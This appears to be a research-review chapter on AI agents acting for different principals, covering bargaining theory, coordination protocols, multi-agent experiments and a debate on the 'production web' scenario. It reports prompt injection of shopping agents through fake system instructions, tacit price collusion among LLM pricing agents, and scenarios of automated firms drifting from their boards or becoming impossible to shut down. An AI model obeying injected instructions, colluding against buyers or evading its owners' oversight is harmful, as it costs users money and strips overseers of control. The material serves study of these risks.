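Making conflict less damaging, with no other change, leaves both firms worse off. The last row is a safe Pareto improvement because the agents behave exactly as they did under the threat of a lawsuit, and the only change is that clashes do less damage. The firms don't need to know how often their agents would have clashed. If the agents never clash, the firms neither gain nor lose.

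This reasoning assumes that agents play two games with the same structure in the same way, a condition that *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states formally for games without obviously bad moves. An agent that works out the real cost of arbitration may behave differently, and its owner may want it to. If firm A secretly tells its agent the true cost while firm B keeps to the agreement, A's agent will always insist, because insisting is worth 1.5 on average and yielding is worth 0.83. The firms therefore need a way to check each other's instructions, at least afterwards.

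*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) builds the improvement into programs that read each other's code. If two programs would otherwise reach a wasteful outcome, and both contain a suitable "renegotiation" step, they switch to an outcome that is at least as good for both principals. This guarantee doesn't extend to anyone else the new outcome affects.

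### Bargaining over side effects

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that a polluter and its neighbours could settle their dispute privately if their rights were clear and bargaining cost little. In practice, finding everyone affected, negotiating with them and enforcing the result often costs more than the agreement is worth. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter by economists, predicts that AI agents will reduce these costs dramatically. Obadia (2026) makes a similar forecast in a programme thesis for ARIA, a British government research funder.

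*Coasean Bargaining at Scale* describes what agreements between agents might look like. Séb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, wrote the essay in a personal capacity. In one of its examples, a delivery truck's agent plans a route through a street where a child has asthma. The residents' agents ask for a clean-air fee, and the truck's agent either pays it or chooses another route. If a neighbour in labour needs to get to hospital, the agents drop the fee to zero or even pay her to take the fastest route.

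*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers two travellers whose agents want the same room. One agent gives up the room in return for virtual currency, which it can later spend on something that matters more to its user. The paper suggests giving every user the same amount of currency. This follows the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who judged a division fair if nobody would prefer someone else's share to their own. But equal budgets don't guarantee equal results. The paper cites preliminary evidence that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users. People without an agent would also need some other way to take part.

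Bargaining also gets harder when everybody has to agree. If a developer needs the consent of every homeowner on a street, one of them can hold out for far more money. Krier proposes that the owners form a club. Each privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software turns the entries into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. He argues that owners do best by answering honestly, because everyone receives the same price and exaggerating can make the deal fail.

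That is not true for every owner. Suppose three owners would accept $10,000, $20,000 and $30,000. They will all accept a common price only if it is at least $30,000. The third owner can enter $45,000, and if the developer is willing to pay that much, everyone gets $45,000. Krier also suggests taxing owners on the value they claim, which would discourage extreme demands. At a tax rate of 1% a year, an owner who valued a $500,000 house at $10 million would owe $100,000 a year instead of $5,000.

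Krier accepts that bargaining needs a government behind it. Somebody has to decide whether residents start with a right to clean air or the truck starts with a right to pass. That decision affects the final outcome as well as who pays, because a poor farmer may sell a right cheaply to get cash. Courts must enforce the payments, and the state must forbid some actions, such as releasing a pathogen, because no price could make them acceptable.

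### What private information costs

Free negotiation would not remove the incentive to misstate what a deal is worth. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that this incentive can prevent good deals however the parties bargain. Hartline (2025), in *A Geometric Analysis of Gains from Trade*, gives a short statement of the theorem. A seller would bear a cost *c* by parting with something that is worth *v* to a buyer, and each knows only their own number. In general, no procedure can do all three of the following when both sides act in their own interest:

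- carry out every trade in which *v* is greater than *c*
- leave both sides willing to take part
- run without a subsidy from outside

In the standard example, *c* and *v* are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The gain *d* = *v* − *c* then has probability density 1 − *d* for gains between 0 and 1. If every worthwhile trade took place, the average gain would be the integral of *d*(1 − *d*) from 0 to 1, which is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. The best procedure that meets the other two conditions completes a trade only if the gain is at least 1/4, so its average gain is the same integral taken from 1/4 to 1, which is 9/64.

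| Procedure | How often they trade | Average gain | Share of the efficient gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every worthwhile trade | 50% | 1/6 | 100% |
| Best achievable | 28% | 9/64 | 84% |
| A fixed price of 0.5, which either side can refuse | 25% | 1/8 | 75% |

One simple procedure achieves the 9/64. The buyer and seller name prices at the same time, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. In one equilibrium, the buyer offers 2*v*/3 + 1/12 and the seller asks for 2*c*/3 + 1/4. If *v* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.4, the buyer offers 0.48 and the seller asks for 0.52, so they don't trade, even though trading would have gained them 0.2 in total.

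A subsidy would solve the problem. If the buyer pays *c* and the seller receives *v*, neither can gain by lying, because neither one's report affects their own price. But an outsider has to contribute *v* − *c* to every trade. The subsidy averages 1/6, as much as the trades are worth.

The theorem still applies when agents negotiate faster, because it already assumes that negotiating takes no time or money. Inspecting an agent's code doesn't help much either, because only the seller knows the lowest price she would accept, and she can give her agent a false one.

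The loss is limited when only two parties are involved. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* that the best procedure always captures at least half of the efficient gain, and that no higher share can be guaranteed. In a market with many buyers and sellers of the same good, the loss can shrink towards zero because nobody has much influence on the price. This doesn't apply to residents who share a street's air, because none of them can buy cleaner air for that street from somebody else.

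*Status Quo Bias in Bargaining* (McKelvey and Page, 2000) also found, under similar assumptions, that when bargainers have private information, even the most efficient procedure favours the status quo. A factory that starts with the right to pollute will sometimes go on polluting even though clean air is worth more to the residents than pollution is to the factory. If the residents start with the right to clean air, the factory will sometimes stay shut when it could have compensated them. Krier's starting rights would therefore affect the amount of pollution even if everyone were equally rich.

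*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) uses the theorem to identify what designers must give up. For example, when a landlord would pay for insulation and a tenant would save on heating, a city could subsidize the agreement or accept that some worthwhile renovations won't happen.

With more than two firms, bargaining can fail for other reasons. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms whose automation weakens demand for one another's products. As in the contract-review game, the firms would do better as a group by limiting automation, but each would gain by breaking an agreement to do so, even if negotiating it cost nothing. The paper adds that an agreement would have to include many firms, none of which can observe how much its rivals have automated. The kind of inspection that Critch and his co-authors describe might let firms observe this,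 but they would still need to include every serious competitor and respond to any that cheated.

### Announcing plans and settling conflicts

Coordination protocols have the narrower aim of stopping agents with different principals from undoing one another's work. Under *MPAC*, each agent announces what it plans to do and which files, dates or budget items it will touch. A coordinating program compares the announcements and reports any overlap to the agents involved. They can accept or dispute the report, and can refer the matter to an arbiter. If nobody settles the conflict in time, the coordinator freezes the contested items. In the strictest mode, agents need the coordinator's approval before changing anything.

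The researchers tried the protocol with agents based on Anthropic's Claude models. In one trial, an engineer's agent planned to fix a security bug in the same code that a colleague's agent planned to tidy up. The coordinator reported the overlap, and both agents independently recommended doing the security fix first. In another trial, three agents reviewed connected pieces of code in 27 seconds with the protocol and 132 seconds without it. This was a single run, and some of the improvement came from working in parallel, because the agents without the protocol had to work one after another.

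The design relies on a trustworthy coordinator. The software rejects some kinds of cheating, such as an agent appointing itself arbiter, but a full defence against agents that lie about their plans is left for future work. The coordinator looks for conflicts by comparing the items that agents say they will change. If two firms each dropped human review of their own contracts, this check would find no conflict because they would be changing different items. The protocol is better suited to colleagues or partners who share a workspace and have already agreed on who settles disputes.

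### Keeping a place for people

Agreements based on inspection favour parties that others can inspect. Some programs cooperate only if they can prove that the other party will too. Such a program can't prove this about a human manager, so it defects against her even if she would have cooperated. Her best reply is to defect too, which earns her firm a payoff of 1, while a program with readable code could have earned 2. The firm's owner therefore has a reason to replace her with a program, even if she is equally fast and skilled.

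Critch and Krueger's direction 29, *human-compatible equilibria*, is about roles that people could keep. They illustrate how someone could lose a role with the example of Alice, who runs a small business and writes a blog to attract clients. Her competitors hire firms that specialize in raising Google rankings, so she hires one to design the blog's layout. When she falls too far behind in the rankings, she lets the firm choose her headlines. She agrees to each step, and eventually the firm replaces her as the blog's writer, producing whole posts by imitating those of more successful companies.

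They give three reasons why a person may lose such a role: being slower than software, making worse decisions, and being unable to show others how she thinks. The last reason could still apply even where people remain good at the work.

Critch and Krueger propose using program equilibrium to define a human-compatible relationship. Let *H* be a person, *P* a program that models her decisions, and *Q* an AI system she deals with. The relationship is human-compatible if *P* and *Q* are in program equilibrium and *P*'s behaviour towards *Q* is an excellent prediction of *H*'s. *Q* could then examine *P* to judge whether *H* will cooperate. Critch and Krueger suggest starting with models from cognitive science, and they hope this will keep people from being shut out of an economy in which machines cooperate by verifying one another.

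But if a model predicts Alice well enough for others to trust her, it could also make her decisions. The definition compares payoffs within the game and leaves out her wage, so her employer might save money by replacing her with *P*. She would keep the role only if it required a person for some other reason. Critch and Krueger give the trivial example of a game that pays only players who pass the check "Are you human?", and they ask whether there are any others. They also warn that the research could help people build networks of AI systems that interact stably with one another but badly with humans.

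People already do business with strangers whose minds they can't read, for example by taking deposits. In the prisoner's dilemma above, if the manager would forfeit a deposit of more than 1 by defecting, the deposit works like the fine in the contract-review game. The other side then needs to verify the deposit and trust her to act in her own interest, but it doesn't need a model of her mind. An arbiter still has to hold the money and decide whether she defected, quickly enough for the machines to keep dealing with her.

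## Experiments with AI agents that act for different people

Researchers have begun to put AI agents together and record what they do. In some experiments, each agent gathers resources for itself and has no principal. In others, the researchers write a principal's wishes into the agent's instructions and use a formula to calculate how well that principal did. A few studies use real people as principals, who can also say whether they are satisfied.

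### Sharing a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) presents GovSim, a simulation in which five agents without principals share a resource for 12 months. In one scenario, the resource is a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose how much to catch, learn what everyone took, and talk. The remaining fish then double in number, up to the lake's limit. When the lake starts full, the agents can take at most 50 tons a month in total, or 10 tons each, without reducing the stock. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses permanently. Two other scenarios, about sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, use the same arithmetic.

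The researchers tested 15 models and ran each one five times per scenario. GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource for all 12 months in 53.3% of its runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus at 46.7% and GPT-4 Turbo at 40%. Of the 13 models in the main comparison, eight never succeeded, and most of those exhausted the resource within about a month. Agents that could communicate overused the resource 21% less than those that couldn't. The resource also lasted longer when the researchers prompted agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did.

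Piatti and colleagues attribute most of the failures to poor reasoning about the long-term effects of a large catch. This is more a lack of ability than a conflict of interest, because even a selfish agent loses when the lake is empty. To test a stronger conflict, they let four GPT-4o agents settle into a routine for three months, then added a newcomer instructed to maximize its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, and the average agent's total catch fell by almost half. In one successful run, the others persuaded the newcomer to take less.

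*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) points out that every agent in GovSim has the same role and the same right to take from the pool. Firms of different sizes do not start out equal in this way. GovSim's agents also cannot make rules that bind one another.

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let the agents make such rules. Five agents again share a lake, but each needs seven units of fish per round and starves when its savings run out. Agents can propose laws, written as short computer programs, that take effect if a majority votes for them. A law can cap catches, move money between agents or expel a member. Rehm tested eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, with a total of 40 runs per condition.

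With plenty of fish, the community lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving in 52.5% of runs without laws and 75% of runs with them, but the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. When the lake shrank until it could feed only four agents, the rates fell to 0% without laws and 2.5% with them. The newer models still failed often, although the starvation rule and the single scenario make it hard to compare their results directly with GPT-4o's in GovSim.

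The agents often proposed laws to expel a member, which could have saved most of the group. But when the preview of a law showed who would be expelled, they passed it only 1.6% of the time, compared with 35.4% for proposed catch limits. Rehm then replayed one vote with small changes to the law. It passed 8% of the time when it expelled a named agent immediately, and 55% when the expulsion would happen in a later crisis and the preview named nobody.

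Letting the agents reason for longer before they proposed and voted raised survival in the worst condition from 2.5% to 27.5%. In all 11 successful runs, the agents reduced the group's size. Giving the community a treasury of 100 units at the start raised survival by the same amount, but ten of the 11 successful runs with a treasury kept all five members. Giving one agent the power to pass laws alone raised survival only to 15%, an increase that could be due to chance. Longer reasoning doesn't always help a group. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning models become free-riders in public goods games, where each player does best by letting the others contribute.

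### People who choose an agent, and users who copy success

In a collective-risk game, group members decide whether to pay towards preventing a disaster that would hurt them all. Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2021), in *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas*, had people play such a game and let some of them delegate their decisions to an artificial agent. People cooperated more when they delegated. One possible reason is that choosing an agent commits a person to a plan before a selfish partner can provoke them into paying less. The participants nevertheless expected agents to contribute less than people would. Someone with that expectation may refuse to join a group of agents that would have cooperated.

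The experiment predates today's language-model agents and doesn't show what happens when people see that somebody else's agent earns more and switch to it. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated this switching in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. Each of 512 simulated users had an assistant based on Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini, told to act either for the group or selfishly. The models wrote their strategies as code, and the assistants played 20-round games in groups of 4 or 64. Each user then compared results with another user chosen at random, and was more likely to copy that user's model and attitude if that user had earned more.

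The researchers used three games. In the public goods game, the group doubles all contributions and divides the result equally. In the collective-risk game, everyone receives 2 if at least half the group contributes, and anyone who doesn't contribute keeps 1. The third game resembles the shared lake. The table gives averages from the end of 100 simulations, each 2,000 generations long. Welfare runs from 0% for the worst possible total payoff to 100% for the best.

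| Game | Welfare in groups of 4 | Welfare in groups of 64 | Unselfish users in groups of 4 | Unselfish users in groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Common resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

The rules of the public goods game partly explain why large groups do so badly. A player who contributes 1 gets back 2 divided by the size of the group, which is 0.50 in a group of 4 and only 0.03 in a group of 64. Willis and colleagues also suggest that some small groups consist entirely of unselfish users by chance, and that other users copy them because they earn a lot. A group of 64 almost never consists entirely of unselfish users.

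The speed and strength of this effect depend on assumptions about how users behave. The simulated users had no brand loyalty, could switch freely and cared only about payoffs. Changing how strongly payoffs influenced copying changed the results, although large groups remained riskier. The assistants couldn't talk to or recognize one another, so they couldn't make the agreements that helped in GovSim.

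### Shopping and haggling

When agents buy and sell for people, researchers can measure how much each principal gains. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft project, simulates a market in which some agents shop for customers and others sell for restaurants or building contractors. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer might want two dishes and outdoor seating. A purchase that meets every requirement is worth twice the average price of the items, and any other purchase is worth nothing. If the items cost $20 on average and the agent buys them for $18 from a restaurant that meets every requirement, the customer gains $22. If the restaurant has no outdoor seating, the customer loses $18.

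GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total gain for customers when the search tool returned the three best matches, but they did worse when they had to write their own searches. Customers' total gain also fell when the tool returned 100 results instead of three, by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses regardless of how many they could see.

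Most agents also accepted the first offer they received. When three identical businesses made offers, the first one won between 60% and 100% of the time. Bansal and colleagues reported a 10- to 30-fold advantage for being first, although in the mildest case, when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, it was only 4.5-fold. A business in such a market gains more by answering quickly than by improving its food or lowering its prices.

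Some businesses tried to deceive the shopping agents with invented awards, false reviews or text that imitated system instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these attempts, but fake instructions often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send all their payments to the dishonest business. The customers lost because their agents made mistakes, not because the agents had other loyalties. The loyalty benchmark PrincipalBench also tests agents against manipulative strangers, but it doesn't measure the effect on a whole market.

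These customers and their tastes were artificial. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), a buyer's agent and a seller's agent haggled over real consumer products. This was a little closer to real trade, although the buyers and sellers were still simulated.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded real people's belongings. In December 2025, 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office each received a $100 budget and told Claude what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. Their agents then posted offers and bargained on Slack for a week without consulting them. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, including one for a snowboard identical to one the buyer already owned. The employees then met to exchange the goods.

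Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, but the employees carried out the deals from only one run, in which Claude Opus 4.5 represented everyone. In two of the others, each person had an even chance of being represented by Opus or by Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. People with Opus made about two more deals on average. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These are large differences in a market where the median price was $12. For example, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

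Principals with weaker agents got worse terms, but it is less clear whether they noticed. Participants saw the results of all four runs before they learned which models had represented them. They rated the fairness of Opus and Haiku deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 is fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results.

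Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. A 17-to-11 split could easily arise by chance, but it also fits a real preference for Opus that the study was too small to confirm. People also rated individual Opus deals 0.2 points higher on a seven-point scale, which could likewise be chance, but the true difference could plausibly be about 0.7 points. The mixed runs were hypothetical, so nobody lost money by having Haiku. People might be more likely to notice a low price if they had to accept it.

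A customer who receives $38 for a bike usually has no way to learn that another agent would have got $65, so even one who cares about the difference may not switch agents. This would slow the copying that Willis and colleagues assume, in which users know roughly how much their peers earn. A company that sells thousands of items can compare agents much more easily than someone with one bike.

Participants' instructions to their agents mattered less than which model the agents ran on. Some participants asked their agents to bargain hard, but this had no statistically significant effect on how often they sold items or on the prices they got, once Anthropic took their higher asking prices into account. So there was no sign of the damaging standoffs that theory predicts between two firm negotiators. But the traders were colleagues who had volunteered, and one asked his agent to be nice because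 he didn't want a reputation as a haggler.

### Prices that rise without an agreement

Agents that sell similar products can also benefit their principals at the expense of buyers. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. Each agent had instructions to maximize its firm's long-run profit. It could see past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself. The agents couldn't send messages to each other, and their instructions didn't mention collusion or reveal that the competitor was also a machine.

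The researchers ran the market 21 times with each of two versions of the instructions. One version emphasized that the agent shouldn't do anything to undermine profitability. The other mentioned that lowering the price usually increases sales. Prices ended up above the competitive level with both versions, but the first led to higher prices and near-monopoly profits. In an August 2026 revision, Fish and colleagues report that the results also hold for GPT-5.2, a much more capable model.

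The researchers examined the agents' notes to find out why prices stayed high. Of 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. The researchers then reset the market to an earlier point, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let the market continue. The agent set higher prices than it had before, so the concern about price wars was at least part of the cause. The agents also tended to respond to a rival's price cut with cuts of their own, which makes undercutting less attractive.

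Real competitors may use different models. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested this case with four firms and four inexpensive models. Lee ran 20 markets of 200 periods each for each of 11 combinations of models. Every unit cost 1 to make. Each firm would earn a profit of 0.08 per period at the competitive price of 1.33, and 0.20 at 2.05, the price that maximized joint profit.

When all four firms raise their price from 1.33 to 2.05, their combined profit rises by 0.48 and buyers' gain, calculated with the standard formula for this kind of market, falls by 0.66. Buyers lose more than the firms gain partly because the share of potential customers who buy nothing rises from 2% to 24%.

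When all four firms used Claude Haiku 4.5, they obtained 79% of the possible increase in profit. The figure was 72% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 24% for a DeepSeek model. Firms that used GPT-5 nano obtained none of it, but buyers didn't benefit, because those firms' prices drifted above even the monopoly level. High prices alone therefore don't prove that agents are cooperating. Lee also cites researchers who argue that simpler learning programs can arrive at high prices because they haven't tried enough alternatives.

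Mixing the models didn't reliably protect buyers. Only the markets with one firm per model were significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. In mixed markets, Gemini tended to set the highest prices, but DeepSeek and Claude earned more by charging a few cents less. Gemini responded to only about one in five new price cuts once the market had settled.

Agents can also avoid competition by dividing up a market. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which language-model firms with long-term memory each specialized in different products without communicating. Lee reports that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) tested two remedies in a market of this type. Telling the agents not to collude didn't reduce collusion, but external enforcement did. Similarly, a fine works in the contract-review game, but a promise doesn't.

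The strongest evidence that this happens outside the laboratory comes from older pricing software that was not based on language models. Assad and colleagues (2024), whose work Lee summarizes, studied German petrol stations. In places with two competing stations, profit margins rose after both adopted such software, but not when only one did.

### What the experiments leave out of competition between firms

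Experiments without principals can show whether agents can manage a shared resource and what kinds of rules they accept. They don't show how agents would behave under an owner who could replace them for earning too little. Simulated principals let researchers repeat a market many times and calculate every gain and loss, but they don't get confused, change their minds or complain. Real principals do, but so far their trials with language-model agents have been short. Project Deal lasted a week, and nobody's livelihood depended on it.

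Competition between firms over many years also involves bankruptcies, new technology and changes in the law. The table shows which studies include comparable changes.

| Study | Whom the agents act for | Can one participant fail while others continue? | Can principals switch agents? | Can participants make binding rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piatti and colleagues | Nobody | No | No principals | No |
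| Rehm | Nobody | Yes, by starving or expulsion | No principals | Yes |
| Willis and colleagues | Simulated users | No | Yes | No |
| Bansal and colleagues | Simulated customers and businesses | No | No | No |
| Fish and colleagues; Lee | Simulated firms | No | No | No |
| Anthropic | Employees | No | No | No |

None of these studies combines all three changes, and none applies any of them to firms. Rehm's agents can starve and can rewrite their laws, but they have no owners. The users in Willis and colleagues' simulation can adopt an agent that scores higher, but the games never change. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that their markets are static, with no agent or business learning from earlier sales.

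These changes could alter the results in either direction. In Lee's mixed markets, the DeepSeek agents earned the most. If every owner switched to DeepSeek as a result, firms would obtain only 24% of the possible gain from collusion. In Willis and colleagues' common-resource game, copying whoever earns more leaves groups of 64 with welfare of only 15%. Competition undermines cooperation in both cases, but in Lee's markets this would benefit buyers, who are outside the group, while in the common-resource game it hurts everyone in the group.

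Bankruptcy could instead push prices up. In Lee's market, a firm that cuts its price to 1.50 while the other three charge 2.05 raises its own profit from 0.20 to 0.34 and reduces each rival's to 0.08. A rival with high fixed costs might not survive that for long, and the remaining firms would find it easier to keep prices high. The pricing experiments can't show this because no firm leaves the market, however much it loses.

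## Which steps of the production web this research reaches

Research that stops any one of the seven steps in the production web scenario could prevent its final outcome, provided that competitors can't reach the same outcome by another route, as they do in Critch's different versions. For each step, the table lists the research that might stop it, what would have to be true for that research to work, and whether the research changes one AI system or how several parties deal with one another.

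| Step | Research that might stop it | What would have to be true | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Firms buy management software | None | | |
| 2. Rivals adopt it or fall behind | Shared control, binding agreements | The deal covers every serious competitor, including newcomers | Relations between firms |
| 3. Automated firms trade mostly with one another | Human-compatible equilibria | Some roles need a person even after software can imitate one | Relations between people and systems |
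| 4. Firms come to pursue production | Combining preferences, truthful reporting | Somebody still sets each firm's objective, and rivals don't punish the firm for following it | One system |
| 5. Banks and regulators fall behind | Binding agreements | Countries with loose rules take part and accept inspection | Relations between states |
| 6. Shutdown becomes impossible | Shared control | Outsiders hold shutdown rights before people depend on the companies | One system with several principals |
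| 7. Companies use up vital resources | Bargaining over side effects | People own the resources and courts enforce their rights | Relations between firms and the people they harm |

Step 1 does no harm by itself. Better intent alignment would speed it up, because managers are more likely to buy software that does what they ask.

### What each line of work could change

Methods for combining preferences act on step 4. Suppose a new factory would earn a company's shareholders 10 and cost its neighbours 15 in spoiled water. Software that gives both groups equal weight won't build it, because the total is −5, but software that counts only shareholders will. A rival with the second kind of software can therefore build the factory and use the 10 to expand. Stopping step 4 across an industry would require every serious competitor to have a similar objective, so something would have to change at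 step 2 first. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch reports Stuart Russell's broader view that the behaviour of a technological society as a whole has to solve the problem of learning human preferences. The methods proposed for chatbots work on one model at a time.

Truthful reporting supports the same step, because a combined objective goes wrong if people exaggerate. Mechanism design, the theory behind it, might also apply to other steps. Critch calls avoiding dangerous RAAPs a mechanism design problem, since the rules under which agents interact make some processes more likely than others. But the mechanisms that Fickinger and colleagues study govern what people show one robot. A mechanism for step 2 would have to get firms to reveal how much of their management they have automated. A firm that faces a limit on automation has an incentive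 to understate how much it uses, so someone would also need a way to inspect its software.

Sharing one system could stop step 2 only if the developers can keep newcomers out. In the first version of the story, researchers publish the algorithm behind the management software, so the developers would have had to agree to share a system before publication. A different remedy from the same research applies at step 6, giving outsiders part of the right to shut a system down. Closing one company only sends its customers to its competitors, so the outsiders would need such rights over most of the production web.

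Delegation games help explain step 2 but don't show how to stop it. The four measures that Sourbut and colleagues propose could still help people choose a remedy. If firms' agents scored high on individual alignment and low on collective capability, making them more obedient would do little, and helping them cooperate would be better. However, the measures might reveal a problem late, because the principals in such a model would be the shareholders, who gain at first.

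Research on binding agreements most directly affects relations between the parties. Firms that can inspect one another's software could each promise to keep human managers as long as the others do, which would stop step 2. States could make similar promises about regulation at step 5. At step 7, people could refuse to sell their water, or demand a price that makes companies use less of it. Whether such agreements help people depends on who takes part. In version 1d, for example, the DAOs reach an agreement that leaves people out.

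### Christiano's objection

Step 4 caused most of the argument in the comments on Critch's post. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, didn't see why the stories called for a new kind of technical research. She considered the management assistants and DAOs misaligned in the ordinary single/single sense, because they fail to serve their own users and owners. Critch replied that he wanted more work in existing fields, such as multi-agent reinforcement learning and social choice. He asked her to point to a decision in which a system had gone against its owner, and offered to explain how a well-aligned system might have made the same decision.

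Paul Christiano asked why a firm aligned with its shareholders would maximize production. He agreed that competition pushes firms to produce and invest efficiently, but argued that an aligned firm could do that too and then use the proceeds as its shareholders wished. He also asked why an aligned chief executive wouldn't tell the board where things were heading. If food and oxygen ran short, he expected aligned machines to work as hard to secure them as to build factories. He read the story as single/single misalignment combined with a serious bargaining failure among the machines, and thought Critch had not explained how either came about.

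Critch agreed that the story involved a bargaining failure and apologized for not making that clearer. He then described how a company could drift away from its board:

1. An automated chief executive meets the board regularly, and the board corrects its course.
2. The board finds that these meetings make the company slow and uncompetitive.
3. It tells the chief executive to act without them. The system may warn that its decisions will then fit the board's wishes less well, but the board tells it to go ahead.
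4. Every board wishes the others would stop, but no one manages to strike a deal. Critch points to antitrust law as one obstacle.

This has the same structure as the contract-review game, with board meetings in place of contract reviews. It also provides much of the explanation missing from step 4.

Christiano still didn't accept that the chief executive was aligned. To him, a system that keeps the board happy with each decision while drifting from what the board really wants was a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree. His chief executive starts out highly aligned and becomes less so whenever the board gives up a check.

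Their disagreement is partly about a word, but it matters at step 6. An obedient company would shut down when its board told it to, however long the board had neglected it. Critch's account explains how boards lose track of their companies, but not why the companies would resist their owners. Step 6 could still happen with obedient companies. Each board could close its own company, but this would ruin its shareholders and leave the rest of the web running, so each board waits for the others. Single/single alignment alone would not prevent this.

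### The cost of keeping human values

More generally, Critch thinks that actors whose only plan for their resources is to acquire more tend to outcompete actors who want something else, such as good relationships between people and their children. If people fail to stop the purely acquisitive actors from replacing them, he regards that as a collective bargaining failure on humanity's part.

Christiano thought this kind of competition would work far too slowly to matter. In his example, actors reinvest 99% of their income on average, while one who cares about people reinvests only 95%. He estimated that this actor's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. He added that taxes typically transfer far more than this from people who save a lot to people who save little.

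The disagreement depends on how fast an actor's wealth grows relative to the economy. If it grows at a constant fraction *g* of the economy's growth rate, the actor keeps 10,000^(*g* − 1) of its original share once the economy has grown 10,000-fold. If growth is proportional to reinvestment, an actor that reinvests 95% while others reinvest 99% has a *g* of about 0.96.

| Actor's growth rate, as a fraction of the economy's | Part of its original share that it keeps |
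|---|---|
| 0.96 | 69% |
| 0.90 | 40% |
| 0.75 | 10% |
| 0.50 | 1% |

On these assumptions, the loss in Christiano's example is 31%, even less than he estimated. But a company whose board meetings delay every deal might grow at half the average rate, and it would lose almost everything. Christiano's view of alignment suggests, however, that a well-aligned company wouldn't need constant meetings to stay loyal. Better alignment would therefore reduce the disadvantage, so even someone who accepts Critch's account of competition has a strong reason to work on it.

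Critch accepted that supporting humans would be a small burden in the long run, but he expected ruthless actors to gain a large advantage early on. He imagined two rival cultures, A and B, that both want to preserve human values. A subculture within A starts to care more about efficient business, but the change is too subtle to prompt the leaders of A and B to negotiate a limit. The subculture makes A more productive, so B lets a similar one grow. The two subcultures then cooperate easily because they want the same simple thing, and they overwhelm the cultures that produced them.

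Christiano asked why the first subculture would get ahead if its AI systems were no less aligned than anyone else's. He also doubted that the two subcultures would cooperate. He argued that an American widget maker that freely shared its methods with Chinese competitors would do worse than one that charged for them, so competition would eliminate the one that shared. Critch answered that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. He said he planned to address the main confusions in a new post.

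Christiano has the stronger argument in this exchange about cooperation, because Critch doesn't explain why firms that compete for profit would help one another for the sake of production. The objection applies less to the 2023 version of the story, in which the companies copy the ambitions of human business leaders and can damage the environment through ordinary profitable trade.

### Whether governments would step in

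Carl Shulman, who writes about AI risk, doubted that governments would allow the production web scenario to happen. He noted that the United States, its NATO allies and Japan together produced more than $40 trillion of the world's economic output, and China more than $14 trillion, out of a total of more than $130 trillion. AI and computing were even more concentrated. He argued that a handful of governments could therefore force a slowdown, and that governments had regulated companies and invaded small countries for much less serious reasons than human extinction. If their AI advisers were honest and highly capable, these governments would learn of the danger in time.

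Shulman concluded that reasonably effective single/single alignment would eliminate most of the risk. He allowed that this could change if AI let tiny firms or countries match the great powers before those powers could block them. Critch was less confident. He gave at least a 10% chance to two or more cultures gradually giving up control of their technology until humanity dies out, and at most about 3% to a single power taking over the world. Both men were giving personal estimates, not results derived from a model.

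Another commenter offered a counterexample involving war instead of trade. Leaders hand military decisions to AI systems they wrongly believe are competent. The systems sincerely recommend automatic threats of retaliation, a malfunction triggers the retaliation, and the war moves too fast for anyone to intervene. Shulman found it implausible that leaders would give such complete control to systems so bad at forecasting. The commenter replied that leaders might trust the systems because they had performed well at other tasks, especially if competition made the leaders eager to deploy them. The example shows that a loyal adviser must also be good at predicting what rivals will do, and that its principal must be able to tell whether it is.

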